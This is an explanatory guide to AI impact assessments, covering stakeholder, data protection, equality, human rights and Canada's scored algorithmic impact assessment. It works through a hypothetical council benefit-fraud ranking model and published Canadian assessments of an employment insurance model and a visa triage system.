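# Impact assessments for AI projects: stakeholder, equality, data protection, human rights and bias

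## What an impact assessment is, and the kinds an AI project may need

An impact assessment is a documented process in which an organisation works out, before it uses a system, whom the system may affect and how, and then decides what to change. Planners and public officials used such assessments for roads, factories and government databases long before they were applied to artificial intelligence. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, defines the practice as identifying "the future consequences of a current or proposed action". The impact is the difference between what would happen with the action and what would happen without it. For example, a benefits office that sends investigators to people's homes already does some harm without software, so an assessment of new software has to establish how the software would increase or reduce that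 harm.

Assessments measure impacts, which are related to harms but distinct from them. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of assessment practices in several fields, gives the example of a hiring algorithm. The impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that somebody unfairly loses the chance of a job. Assessors choose which impacts to define and measure, and a bad choice can produce figures that miss what people actually suffer. Data & Society therefore recommends identifying the harms first and then deciding how to measure them.

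### A council that wants to rank benefit claims

Suppose a city council pays benefits to tens of thousands of residents and employs a small team of fraud investigators, who can check only a fraction of the claims. The council wants a model trained on records of past investigations to score every claim, so that investigators can start with the highest-scoring ones. The model would not stop anyone's payments by itself, but claimants with high scores may face letters, interviews and demands for bank statements, and sometimes have a payment suspended during the check. The training records are also flawed, because they reflect whom investigators chose to look at as well as who had committed fraud.

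Each party's legal duties in such a project depend on its role. In data protection law, the council is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and it remains the controller even if a software company runs the model on its behalf. Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A council that buys the model is a deployer and the vendor is the provider, but a council whose own data team builds the model is both. The Act sets strict duties for high-risk AI systems, which fall into listed categories such as systems that decide on benefits, credit or jobs.

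Equality law forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, which are traits such as sex, race or disability. Even if the council's data has no field for disability, the model may rank disabled claimants higher on the list, for instance if their circumstances change more often and the model treats frequent changes as suspicious.

The laws that bind the council depend on where the city is. A British council must follow the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Equality Act 2010. A council in an EU member state must follow the GDPR itself, the AI Act and its own country's equality law.

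### The steps that assessments share

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British survey of methods for assessing AI, found no standard process or common vocabulary, though most methods had the same components. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, has since issued guidance on AI impact assessment as ISO/IEC 42005. The names of the steps vary between methods, but their order is fairly stable.

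A team first decides whether the project needs an assessment. Some laws set a threshold. The GDPR, for example, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), from the EU data protection regulators in the Article 29 Working Party, advises organisations to carry one out whenever it is unclear whether one is required.

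Next the team describes the system. The headings in the ISO standard include the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, the quality of its data, the model, and the place and languages in which it will operate. As well as the model, the council needs to describe how many claims investigators will take from the list, what they will see on the screen, and what happens to a claimant in the meantime. The same score will have very different effects depending on whether it leads to a phone call or automatically freezes a payment.

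The next step is to list the stakeholders, meaning anyone who affects the project or is affected by it. ISO separates the people a system affects directly from other interested parties. Claimants are the obvious entry on the council's list. It also includes their partners and children, who live on the same money; their landlords, who are waiting for rent; the local advice charities that will handle the appeals; and the investigators, whose work the ranking changes.

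To identify harms, teams usually hold a workshop and work through prompts. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the prompts may start from a list of human rights, the known risks of a technology, or scenarios such as system failure and deliberate misuse. Systems also do harm when they work exactly as specified, as Data & Society points out, and teams can easily miss these harms. Facial recognition, for example, can lead to a wrongful arrest through a false match, but it can also deter people from joining a protest however accurate it is. In the council's case, an honest claimant may be ranked at the top of the list by mistake, and even a very accurate ranking might frighten eligible people out of claiming.

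The team then rates each risk. The Article 29 Working Party defines a risk as a scenario that describes an event and its consequences, estimated by severity and likelihood. The European Data Protection Board's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*, released for public consultation in March 2026, notes that organisations often use scales of two to five levels. Multiplying the two ratings is a common shortcut, but it can mislead. On a five-point scale, a family losing its home (severity 5, likelihood 1) scores 5, and so does a needless letter that nearly every claimant receives (severity 1, likelihood 5). The Board warns against treating such risks as equal, because a very severe consequence may be unacceptable even when it is rare. The ratings also depend on who makes them. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts the Canadian government's process, in which the project team sets the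 priorities, with one designed for Britain's National Health Service, in which a panel of patients, doctors and nurses takes part.

The team chooses a safeguard for each risk it cannot accept, then rates the risk again to find what remains, called the residual risk. The council might require an investigator to read the whole file before suspending a payment, or drop a data field that adds little accuracy. It might also send investigators a random sample of claims alongside the ranked ones, so that future training records depend less on old suspicions. If no safeguard is enough, the remaining option is not to build or use the system.

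Someone with authority then signs off the assessment. The EDPB template offers four decisions: reject the processing, consult the regulator, approve, or approve on stated conditions. A consultant may do the work, but under the GDPR the controller stays accountable for it.

The last step is review, which is ongoing because the council will retrain its model and the benefit rules will change. A team can easily miss small changes adding up to a large one, so many methods also set a date for the next review, as the Ada Lovelace Institute notes. In practice, teams go back and forth between all these steps, because a new safeguard can change the severity or likelihood of other risks.

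### Audits, conformity assessments and risk registers

Impact assessments are easily confused with other checks that organisations run on their systems, such as audits. Clarke (2009), in *Privacy impact assessment*, says that an assessment takes place before or alongside development, while an audit examines a system that already exists. Tancock, Pearson and Charlesworth (2010), in *The Emergence of Privacy Impact Assessments*, also reserve audits and compliance checks for existing systems. A year after launch, an auditor could count how many of the claimants the council investigated had done nothing wrong. An assessor working before launch has no such record and must reason from old data, similar systems elsewhere and what claimants and investigators say.

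Audits and impact assessments overlap. The Ada Lovelace Institute says audits can form part of an assessment, and it found that some methods use the word "audit" for activities that others call assessment. A bias audit of a finished model that nobody has used yet falls between the two, because the model exists but has not yet affected any claimants.

A conformity assessment checks a system against set requirements. *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that this happens before a product reaches the market, so it differs from an impact assessment in its fixed list of requirements, not its timing. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, arranges assurance techniques along a spectrum. Impact assessment is at one end, where future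 harms are uncertain and assessors have to use judgement, and mathematical proof that a system meets its specification is at the other. For example, a checklist can cover whether the provider has documented its training data, but assessors need judgement to decide whether the council may investigate lone parents twice as often as other claimants.

A general risk register often lists risks to the organisation that keeps it. In 2021, CDEI described risk assessment as a search for risks that might disrupt the business carrying it out, such as damage to its reputation. DSIT's later definition includes bias and privacy as well as reputation, so a document's label doesn't reliably show whose risks it covers. The council's register might contain the line "press coverage of wrongful accusations", where an impact assessment would have "claimant goes six weeks without rent money". The two risks need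 different responses, because a good press office can deal with the coverage but does nothing for the claimant. Similarly, the Article 29 Working Party says that a controller cannot discharge its responsibility for people's rights by buying insurance.

### Where the practice came from

All of these assessments are modelled on environmental impact assessment. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and it took effect on 1 January 1970, the first of many such laws around the world. The early requirement was for a document, the environmental impact statement. Clarke describes how people living near large projects grew cynical when they saw that a developer could satisfy the law with a statement that glossed over the problems. The word "assessment" came to mean a wider process that included publication, public consultation and review, with the statement as its final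 document.

Clarke traces the term "privacy impact assessment" to a local ordinance in Berkeley, California, in the early 1970s, but the practice didn't spread until the mid-1990s. The GDPR made a version of it compulsory across the EU in May 2018. Human rights assessment grew after 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed principles under which companies should identify and address their effects on human rights. AI versions followed in the late 2010s. A 2019 Canadian directive requires federal departments to assess their automated decision systems. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records that companies such as Facebook and Google were commissioning their own human rights assessments.

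### The questions the council would have to answer

Seven assessments could apply to the benefits model, each with its own central question:

- Stakeholder impact assessment (SIA), a voluntary assessment that the team revisits at design, development and deployment: who stands to gain or lose from the ranking, including people who will never claim a benefit?
- Algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), often a scored questionnaire: how seriously could this system affect people, and how strict must its safeguards be?
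- Data protection impact assessment (DPIA): does the council need to use these personal data in this way, and what could that do to the people concerned?
- Equality impact assessment (EqIA): would the ranking work differently for people with different protected characteristics?
- Human rights impact assessment (HRIA), usually voluntary: which internationally recognised rights could the ranking infringe, and how would the council put that right?
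- Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires of certain deployers of high-risk systems: whose rights does this particular council's use of the model put at risk?
- Bias audit, a measurement that an independent auditor sometimes carries out: do the model's scores or mistakes differ between groups?

### Three senses of "required"

People who say that a project "requires" an impact assessment may mean any of three things. The plainest is that a statute requires it, as with the DPIA and the FRIA. A controller that skips a compulsory DPIA, or does it incorrectly, risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

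The internal rules of a government or funder may also make an assessment compulsory. Canada's directive, for example, is government policy that binds federal departments but not private companies. Among lenders, the World Bank issued its first operational directive on environmental assessment in 1989. By June 2009, according to IAIA, 66 financial institutions had adopted the Equator Principles, a shared set of environmental and social standards for the projects they finance. A developer who refuses to follow a lender's rules may lose the loan even without breaking any law. Such rules apply only where the rule-maker has authority, and it may choose to apply them less widely. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, requires central departments that deal with the public to publish a standard record of their algorithmic tools, but only recommends this to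 local councils.

In the third sense, an assessment is required in practice because it is how an organisation usually proves that it has met some other duty. The EqIA is the main example. The Equality Act 2010 obliges British public bodies to have due regard to equality in their work, but it does not mention impact assessments. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* tells public bodies to consider and document the effects on equality, and notes that the resulting document is often called an equality impact assessment. An English council that launched its ranking model without one would not have broken the Act by that omission alone. But if a claimant took it to court, the council would have to show in some other way that it had thought about equality before it decided, which is hard without a record from the time.

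## Stakeholder impact assessment

The voluntary stakeholder impact assessment (SIA) has a wider scope than the data protection and equality assessments. It covers any effect an AI project may have on people's lives, whether or not the effect involves personal data or protected characteristics.

The method comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), official guidance that the Institute produced with two government offices, includes a prototype of the form for public bodies. The government called for an update in its 2021 National AI Strategy. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) introduces the series of eight workbooks that followed, written mainly for civil servants. Two of them cover the SIA.

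The workbooks contain more questions than the prototype did, for example about freedom of assembly and the right to a fair trial, but they call for less openness. In 2019 Leslie told teams to open the first assessment to the public if they expected significant effects, and to publish the SIA before launch. In the workbooks, the amount of consultation depends on the likely impact, and the instructions for the stage before launch no longer mention publication. A council could follow them and hold a public consultation without publishing the completed form.

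### The four values

Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One*, accept that no fixed list of values would satisfy everyone. They start instead from four kinds of harm that AI can cause: loss of autonomy, loss of human contact, poor or dangerous results, and discrimination. The matching values, drawn from medical ethics and human rights, are respect, connect, care and protect. The Institute calls these the SUM values because they should "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work. To illustrate them, Leslie and colleagues imagine psychiatrists using software that analyses a patient's speech and suggests follow-up questions.

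Respect concerns the dignity of each person. The team asks whether the people affected can still make free and informed decisions, have their say and keep a private life. A psychiatric patient might not want software listening to her at all. In the council's case, a claimant may not know that a score exists, so she has no chance to explain why her circumstances changed three times in a year.

Connect concerns relations between people. The team asks whether the system weakens trust and human contact, and whether everyone with a stake has had a voice in the project. The speech software could spoil the conversation between patient and doctor even if its suggestions were good. Benefits staff also depend on trust, and claimants who suspect that a phone call could raise their score may stop ringing for help with the form.

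Care is about wellbeing, so the team looks for physical and mental harm, including harm from misuse. Software trained on poor data could make errors that harm patients, and a fraud interview can make an ill claimant's health worse even if the investigator finds no fraud.

Protect covers justice and the public interest. The team asks about equal treatment and fair hearings, and about people in other countries and future generations. Speech software trained on one part of the population may not work well for the rest. The council would have to ask whether investigators will keep returning to the same few streets because of its old records.

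### Whether to build the system at all

Before the first SIA, the team writes a Project Summary Report. In it, the team describes the system and its data, lists the stakeholders, considers how members' backgrounds might limit what they notice, and plans whom to consult. The team then uses the report to fill in the SIA.

The current form is in the second workbook, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). The form begins with an item that the 2019 prototype lacked, in which the team must say "whether building an AI model or tool is the right solution". The team must consider existing processes, users' needs, the available data, its own staff and money, the nature of the policy problem, and whether AI suits the complexity of the setting.

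The council would find this hard to answer well, and "not yet" would be a reasonable answer at this point. Its training records are flawed, and it has alternatives to consider. If many overpayments come from honest mistakes, a clearer form and a reminder to report changes might recover more money than a ranking would, without accusing anybody. The council doesn't know how many do, but its investigators could find out by checking a random sample of claims for a few months.

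However, by the time a team fills in the form, someone has usually already promised the system to someone else. Leslie and colleagues seem aware of this. In their workbook's role-play, a planning authority considers a model that would classify every site in a borough as suitable or unsuitable for housing. One of the fictional team members taking part in the assessment is a product manager who proposed the project and has wanted for some time to move into AI work.

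### The rest of the design form

The next questions concern the target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The team states how it defines this outcome and whether that is "a fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition". The council wants to find fraud, but its records may show only that an investigation ended with a lower payment. A model trained on that outcome would treat a claimant who misread the form the same as one who invented a tenant. The council could relabel the old cases, if the files contain enough detail, or acknowledge that the model predicts overpayment rather than fraud.

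The next part of the form covers effects on individuals, including their autonomy, personal development, health, freedom of thought and expression, and privacy. One of the questions about autonomy is "How might it enhance or diminish their autonomy?" The council should think first about people who are entitled to a benefit and decide not to apply.

Suppose people hear that the council uses a computer to pick out cheats. A woman who cleans offices on irregular hours is entitled to help with her rent, but her income changes every month and she is afraid of getting a figure wrong. She has also heard that a neighbour's payments stopped during a check. She borrows from her sister instead of claiming, so the model never scores her and therefore makes no error about her.

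A data protection or equality assessment could easily miss this harm. The woman never applied, so the council doesn't process her data for the ranking, and an assessor who follows the data will not come across her. An equality assessor compares groups, and will find no difference to report if fear keeps people away at the same rate in every group. A thoughtful assessor might still raise the problem on either form, but no question would lead straight to it. The council's figures could even hide the harm, because a fall in claims after launch would look like fraud prevention.

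Once the council has found the harm in an SIA, it could describe the checks accurately in its letters, promise not to stop any payment until an investigator has spoken to the claimant, and ask advice charities whether people are staying away.

The longest part of the form deals with relationships, society and the natural world. It has twelve questions, although one, about discriminatory harassment, appears twice. Some overlap with the legal assessments, and the form's instructions are to use its privacy and equality questions to supplement a DPIA and an equality impact assessment. Others go further and cover whether the system could affect public participation, access to varied information, or people's ability to get a remedy when something goes wrong. A claimant can appeal against a suspended payment, for example, but she can hardly challenge a score that nobody has told her about. The council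 would need to decide what to say about the ranking in its letters and who will answer questions about it.

After the printed questions, the team writes its own, based on the sector and the particular use. A benefits adviser might ask what happens to claimants who have no bank statements because they live on cash, or whose post goes to an old address. General forms rarely contain such questions, so the quality of this part depends heavily on who takes part. Finally, the team uses what it has learned to correct the list of stakeholders and the consultation plan in the Project Summary Report.

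### After training and after launch

The development part of the form is short. After training and testing the model, the team compares its actual objective, design and test results with the original assessment and considers whether any new concerns have come up. The comparison matters because data scientists often have to change a plan to make it work. The council's team might find too few proven frauds to train on and add several hundred cases of honest error. That would be an understandable technical decision, but it would undo what the council had agreed about the target variable.

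Leslie and colleagues include a change of this kind in their housing exercise. The fictional team finds that its model classifies too few sites as suitable, because it accepts only sites with little green or public space. The team removes that feature, and the model produces more sites. In the completed SIA, the team records the change, notes that the first assessment had not covered it, and promises close monitoring. The team has followed the procedure and recorded the risk, but the harm still occurs after launch, when a developer applies to build over a community garden.

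The team completes the deployment part once the system is running. It looks for unintended harm, decides how to reduce or redress it, and checks whether the population or the surrounding rules have changed since training. In 2019 Leslie also asked teams to compare the existing SIA with the system's real effects, and the housing exercise uses the same question. Leslie and colleagues use children's social care to show how a model goes out of date. Past data may link a parent's own time in foster care as a child to a higher risk of abuse. If foster care then improves, the link weakens, but the old model still gives that history the same weight. The council would face a similar problem if a new rule made claimants report their earnings every month, because a model that flags frequent changes as suspicious would suddenly flag far more people.

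If retraining can't solve the problem, the team can withdraw the system, a step termed "deprovisioning" in the workbooks. In the exercise, participants choose between updating the housing model and withdrawing it. An update protects green space but leaves local businesses unhappy. Withdrawal gives residents time to debate what "affordable" housing means, but building slows to its earlier pace and the borough may miss its target.

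### Signatures and review dates

Each part of the SIA form has spaces for the date, the team members involved and the outside stakeholders consulted, but no line for a signature. In the housing exercise, the team votes on whether to build and sends a recommendation to the council, which makes the decision. The form doesn't require the name of the person who decides, so a real council would have to add it.

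Teams set the date of the next review at the development stage and again at each review after launch, along with dates for public consultation. Leslie and colleagues say the interval should be proportionate to the system's possible impact but give no maximum. They also want teams to reassess when the model, the law or the population changes. For the ranking model, a first review after three months would make sense, since payments stop and rents fall due within weeks. After that the council might review it every six months and whenever it retrains the model or the benefit rules change.

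### Who uses it

The Ministry of Justice, which runs prisons and courts in England and Wales, helped shape the method before adopting a version of it. According to its *Principles to Practice* (2025), Turing researchers began interviewing Ministry staff in 2018, and this work contributed to the SUM values. In its own AI and Data Science Ethics Framework, published in June 2025, the Ministry kept the three phases and the stakeholder exercises but replaced the SIA's questions with others under five principles: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility.

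At the design stage, a Ministry of Justice team holds a workshop and completes the "litmus test" in the Ministry's *Design Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025). The test includes questions on long-term social risks, human oversight and whether people outside the team can challenge the output. It has no direct question about people's freedom to make their own decisions, so a team using it would be less likely to think of claimants who never apply. But the Ministry is clearer than the Institute about approval. Its *Development phase activity booklet* includes yes-or-no questions on whether the team knows who is approving the model and whether somebody has signed off the risks.

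The Ministry has tried the framework on several projects, including the Violence in Prisons Estimator, a tool that estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner may be involved in over the next year. The lead data scientist said the process helped his team reassure its partners and plan monitoring, but he didn't mention any harm the team discovered or any change to the tool. The framework was still in place in December 2025, when the Ministry of Justice (2025) introduced separate guidance for its engineers to use alongside it.

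The Alan Turing Institute also wrote a version for the Department for Business and Trade. Its *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023) makes the SIA one of fourteen entries in a project log, alongside a data protection assessment, a bias self-assessment and a record of who is responsible for what. The log makes it easier to see whether a team has skipped the SIA, but whether teams fill in the log still depends on departmental practice.

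No statute requires public bodies to carry out an SIA. Leslie and colleagues recommend one in addition to DPIAs and equality impact assessments. They call both of those obligatory, although the Equality Act does not require equality impact assessments. Government guidance is moving towards the SIA's wider scope. *Building trust in data and AI* (Data in government, 2025) explains that the Data and AI Ethics Framework now includes societal impact among its principles. A council that follows the framework needs some way to examine societal impact, and an SIA is one option.

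### Deciding what is unacceptable

An SIA produces no score, and the law sets no threshold to compare its findings with, so a team can describe every harm accurately and still not know whether the project should stop. Leslie and colleagues say the team should weigh the values against one another in open discussion and write down its reasons.

They suggest two ways of weighing. One is to compare consequences and choose the option that does the most good overall. The other is to ask whether the project breaks a principle that nobody should break, whatever the benefits. Suppose the council expects its ranking to recover an extra £400,000 a year and 50 eligible households to stop claiming £4,000 each. The households lose £200,000, so on a crude count of consequences the ranking does more good than harm. If 150 households stop claiming, they lose £600,000 and the harm is greater. Somebody who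 reasons from principle may reject the ranking in both cases, because people should not lose support they are entitled to through fear of a false accusation.

The two methods therefore give different results when 50 households drop out, and the SIA provides no way to choose between them. Leslie and colleagues call the choice "a tricky matter" that may depend on context. In their example, an automated planning system would speed up housebuilding but remove conversations between residents and council staff. They explain how each method would treat that trade-off but do not say which method is right.

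Much therefore depends on the quality of the discussion. Leslie and colleagues list six conditions for a good one. Participants should be impartial, free from pressure, sincere, consistent and respectful, and the discussion should include everyone whose interests are at stake. They reason that people who must justify their views to everyone affected will drop arguments that serve only themselves. A written record lets others check the arguments later. This is a fair defence of working without a score. A score would also rest on somebody's judgement of how bad a harm is, and readers might not notice that judgement.

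Real discussions seldom meet these conditions, as the paper acknowledges. Powerful people steer them, and participants with less education or status find it harder to be heard. The paper recommends that facilitators watch for such imbalances and offer training and resources to those who need them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Impact Assessment*, a page from its online course, gives the same advice. Following it would help a claimant speak up at a council workshop, but she would still have no vote on the budget, and the council could record her objection and carry on. Discussion also can't supply missing facts. Nobody at the workshop knows whether 50 or 150 households would drop out, and the crude count of consequences depends on that number.

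The adopters have added some firmer rules. In the version for the Department for Business and Trade, teams score the severity and likelihood of harm from 1 to 4, and a score above 1 on either should generally lead to in-depth consultation. Teams can also rate a risk factor as "prohibitive" if the possible harm is so severe, widespread or hard to reverse that safeguards can't make up for it. This rating comes closer than the scores to a rule for stopping a project, though the team still decides when to apply it.

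The Ministry of Justice has its teams rank the five principles by priority and agree on "red lines" at the start, such as types of data they will not use. It gives less guidance on what to do after a bad answer. One yes-or-no question is whether the use is free from any risk to fundamental rights, and a team working on a prison tool could hardly say yes. The booklet has space for the team to justify its answer but no instruction to stop. The ministry's *Deployment phase activity booklet* is more specific about systems in use. Teams confirm that they have a process for intervening when a key indicator crosses a preset limit, and a plan for taking the model offline.

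The council could use the same idea for the harm its SIA found. Before launch, it could commit to suspending the ranking if new claims fell more than 5% below the trend in similar areas nearby, and to finding out why before restarting it. Choosing a limit, whether 2%, 5% or 10%, means judging how many people the council is prepared to see frightened out of claiming, so it should agree the figure with claimants and advice charities while it can still choose not to build the model.

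## Algorithmic impact assessment by scored questionnaire

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) can provide a score and a rule about what follows from it, both of which the stakeholder impact assessment lacks. The best-known version is the questionnaire that Canada's 2019 directive requires federal departments to complete.

A benefits ranking like the council's would need an AIA if a Canadian federal department ran it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers systems that support a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive does not bind city councils, but the questionnaire has an open licence, so any council could use it.

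### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55 points and questions about the effects of the decision for up to 52. The rest come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

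The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as bias testing, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of these points deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise, the raw score stands. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

Suppose the council's team fills in the form and gets 12 points for the project, 7 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 2 for the type of decision, 30 for its effects and 34 for the data. (These subtotals are invented, but the rules are the current ones.) The raw score is 94 out of 169, or 56%, which is Level III. If the team has 61 mitigation points, or 79%, the project stays at Level III. One more point would raise the mitigation score to 80.5% and earn the deduction. The project's score would then fall to 79.9, or 47%, which is Level II.

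That last point could come from almost any measure on the mitigation list, such as keeping a log of changes to the model. The council could also earn the deduction without consulting anybody, because the other measures are worth 67 points and it needs only 62.

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system it built. It must publish the final version on the government's open data website, whatever the impact level. It must also review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

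### What each level triggers

The score bands and peer review rules below are current. The peer review rules come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The columns other than these two follow the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Notice to the public | Approval to operate |
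|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | None | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | Plain-language notice | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Made by a person | Notice and a published description of the system | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Made by a person | Notice and a published description of the system | Treasury Board |

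The Government of Canada has amended the directive since 2023. A November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed notice at every level and approval by a senior official at Levels I and II. It kept the rule that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The one mitigation point would therefore matter a good deal to the council. At Level III, its most senior official would have to approve the ranking and a person would have to make every final decision, but neither rule would apply at Level II.

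Peer reviewers must check the AIA first. If they find answers that don't match the evidence, they pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The department then publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

### Rules that use categories instead of scores

Other general assessment rules mostly start from a category. A system is either inside it or outside it, and nobody adds up points.

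In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. The agency must also conduct an independent internal review and have an official accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements, unless they have a waiver or an extension.

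When rules apply only to a category of systems, people can dispute whether a particular system belongs to it. An American agency that uses a fraud ranking could say that the ranking is not a "principal basis" for suspending a payment, because an investigator decides. A claimant could answer that no investigator would have opened her file without the ranking. The Canadian rules avoid this dispute by covering any system that supports a decision.

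Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations that use high-risk AI in the state to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It exempted some small employers from this duty. High-risk systems are those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and essential government services. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, which gave members another session to rework it. The current statute may no longer contain the 2024 duty, so it is worth checking before planning around it.

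ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance published in May 2025, is voluntary and sets no deadline. It is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and each organisation decides which systems need a full assessment. The guidance matters most to organisations seeking certification under a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which requires them to assess the impacts of their AI systems.

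### What a single score gets right

The main advantage of a score is consistency. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, even if one has a cautious manager and the other is under pressure from a minister to deliver results. The consequences of each level are also fixed in advance. At Level III, for example, a human must make the decision, and the department can't choose to automate it.

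Publication also lets outsiders check the answers and the arithmetic, but assessments from different years are hard to compare because the questionnaire changes. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, an earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the team in charge still regards the AIA as a work in progress.

Scoring may also encourage departments to aim for a low level. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, points out that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. A higher level means more work and more senior approval, so a team in a hurry has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible answers. The team can also see immediately how its choice affects the score, because the Canadian tool scores closed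 questions in real time, as *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) notes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. A team that has never looked into a risk can therefore score lower than one that has looked and found a problem.

### A benefits model at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system quite similar to the council's. The system is a machine-learning model for employment insurance, the federal benefit for people out of work. The department has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives, and it had a backlog. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and send officers the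 rest.

The project scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. On the scale used in 2024, which had a maximum of 126 points, that is just under 24%, and three more points would have put the project at Level II.

Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points. The department got four points for using several data sources and another four because the system connects to other IT systems. It rated the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point each. If the other options on those questions score two, three and four, giving rights the highest rating instead of the lowest would have added three points, fewer than the connection to other IT systems did.

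The ratings look generous. The department said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. It described the worst case as a claimant who is owed more money but whose claim the model marks as "no change", but did not estimate how many people that would affect or how much they would lose. It justified its ratings for rights and for equality with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, which explain why the department wanted the model but have nothing to do with claimants' rights.

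Some points count in the department's favour. The model handles only terminated or dormant claims, so a mistake is less likely to leave somebody without this month's rent. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" cases by hand, and an officer will recalculate a claim if the claimant gets in touch. But Level I did not require the department to tell claimants about the model, so most of them would have no reason to get in touch.

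Level I also meant no peer review. A reviewer would probably have questioned the repeated sentences, and might have noticed that the department claimed a mitigation point for a closed system with no connection to any other, after saying that it connects to other IT systems. The whole scheme has a design weakness, because a department's answers determine whether anyone reviews them, so a project wrongly placed at Level I is the least likely to be corrected.

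### A visa system at Level II

Canada's immigration department uses another system to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. It can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the published AIA with discussions among applicants on Reddit.

The system scored Level II. The department rated its effects on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that it only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings. Applicants described long waits and refusals they could not understand. One pregnant woman had applied for visas so her parents could support her around the birth. The department had already refused them once, and she feared another refusal would harm their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that waiting and uncertainty are themselves harms,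 which the AIA does not adequately capture.

The posts can't show how much of the waiting the sorting system causes. People with bad experiences may be more likely to post, only about 5% of the posts were clearly about temporary visas, and officers made the refusals. The AIA doesn't show this either, because it contains little about how sorting affects processing. Only nine of its 65 risk questions required a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents, such as those on bias testing, are not public.

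Peer review helped in this case by adding detail that the AIA lacked. The National Research Council's published review identified the model as a decision tree and explained how the department had trained and tested it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers looked mainly at the modelling, however, so they were unlikely to encounter families waiting for visas.

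### Adding up harms that are not alike

The remaining problem is adding the points together, which better answers would not solve. A system that got the maximum 52 points for its effects and none on any other question would score 31%, or Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score like that, but the example shows that severe effects on people can't take a project to Level III without points from other questions, so low scores for data and technology can offset them.

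The 15% deduction has a similar flaw, because it applies to the whole score regardless of what the safeguards are for. The council could qualify for it largely with audit trails and privacy measures, which are worth having but don't help an honest claimant whose payments stop during a check.

The questions have improved since the employment insurance assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added two questions, one about the effect on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks and one about data that could stand in for protected characteristics. Both would be useful to the council. The form is still mainly about "clients", so the team could easily miss the cleaner who is too frightened to claim unless it consults people who know her.

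Oversight may be improving too. In an earlier consultation by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, stakeholders called for better AIAs and stronger supervision. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* later proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance before launch. This would make someone accountable for the questionnaire but would not change how it is scored.

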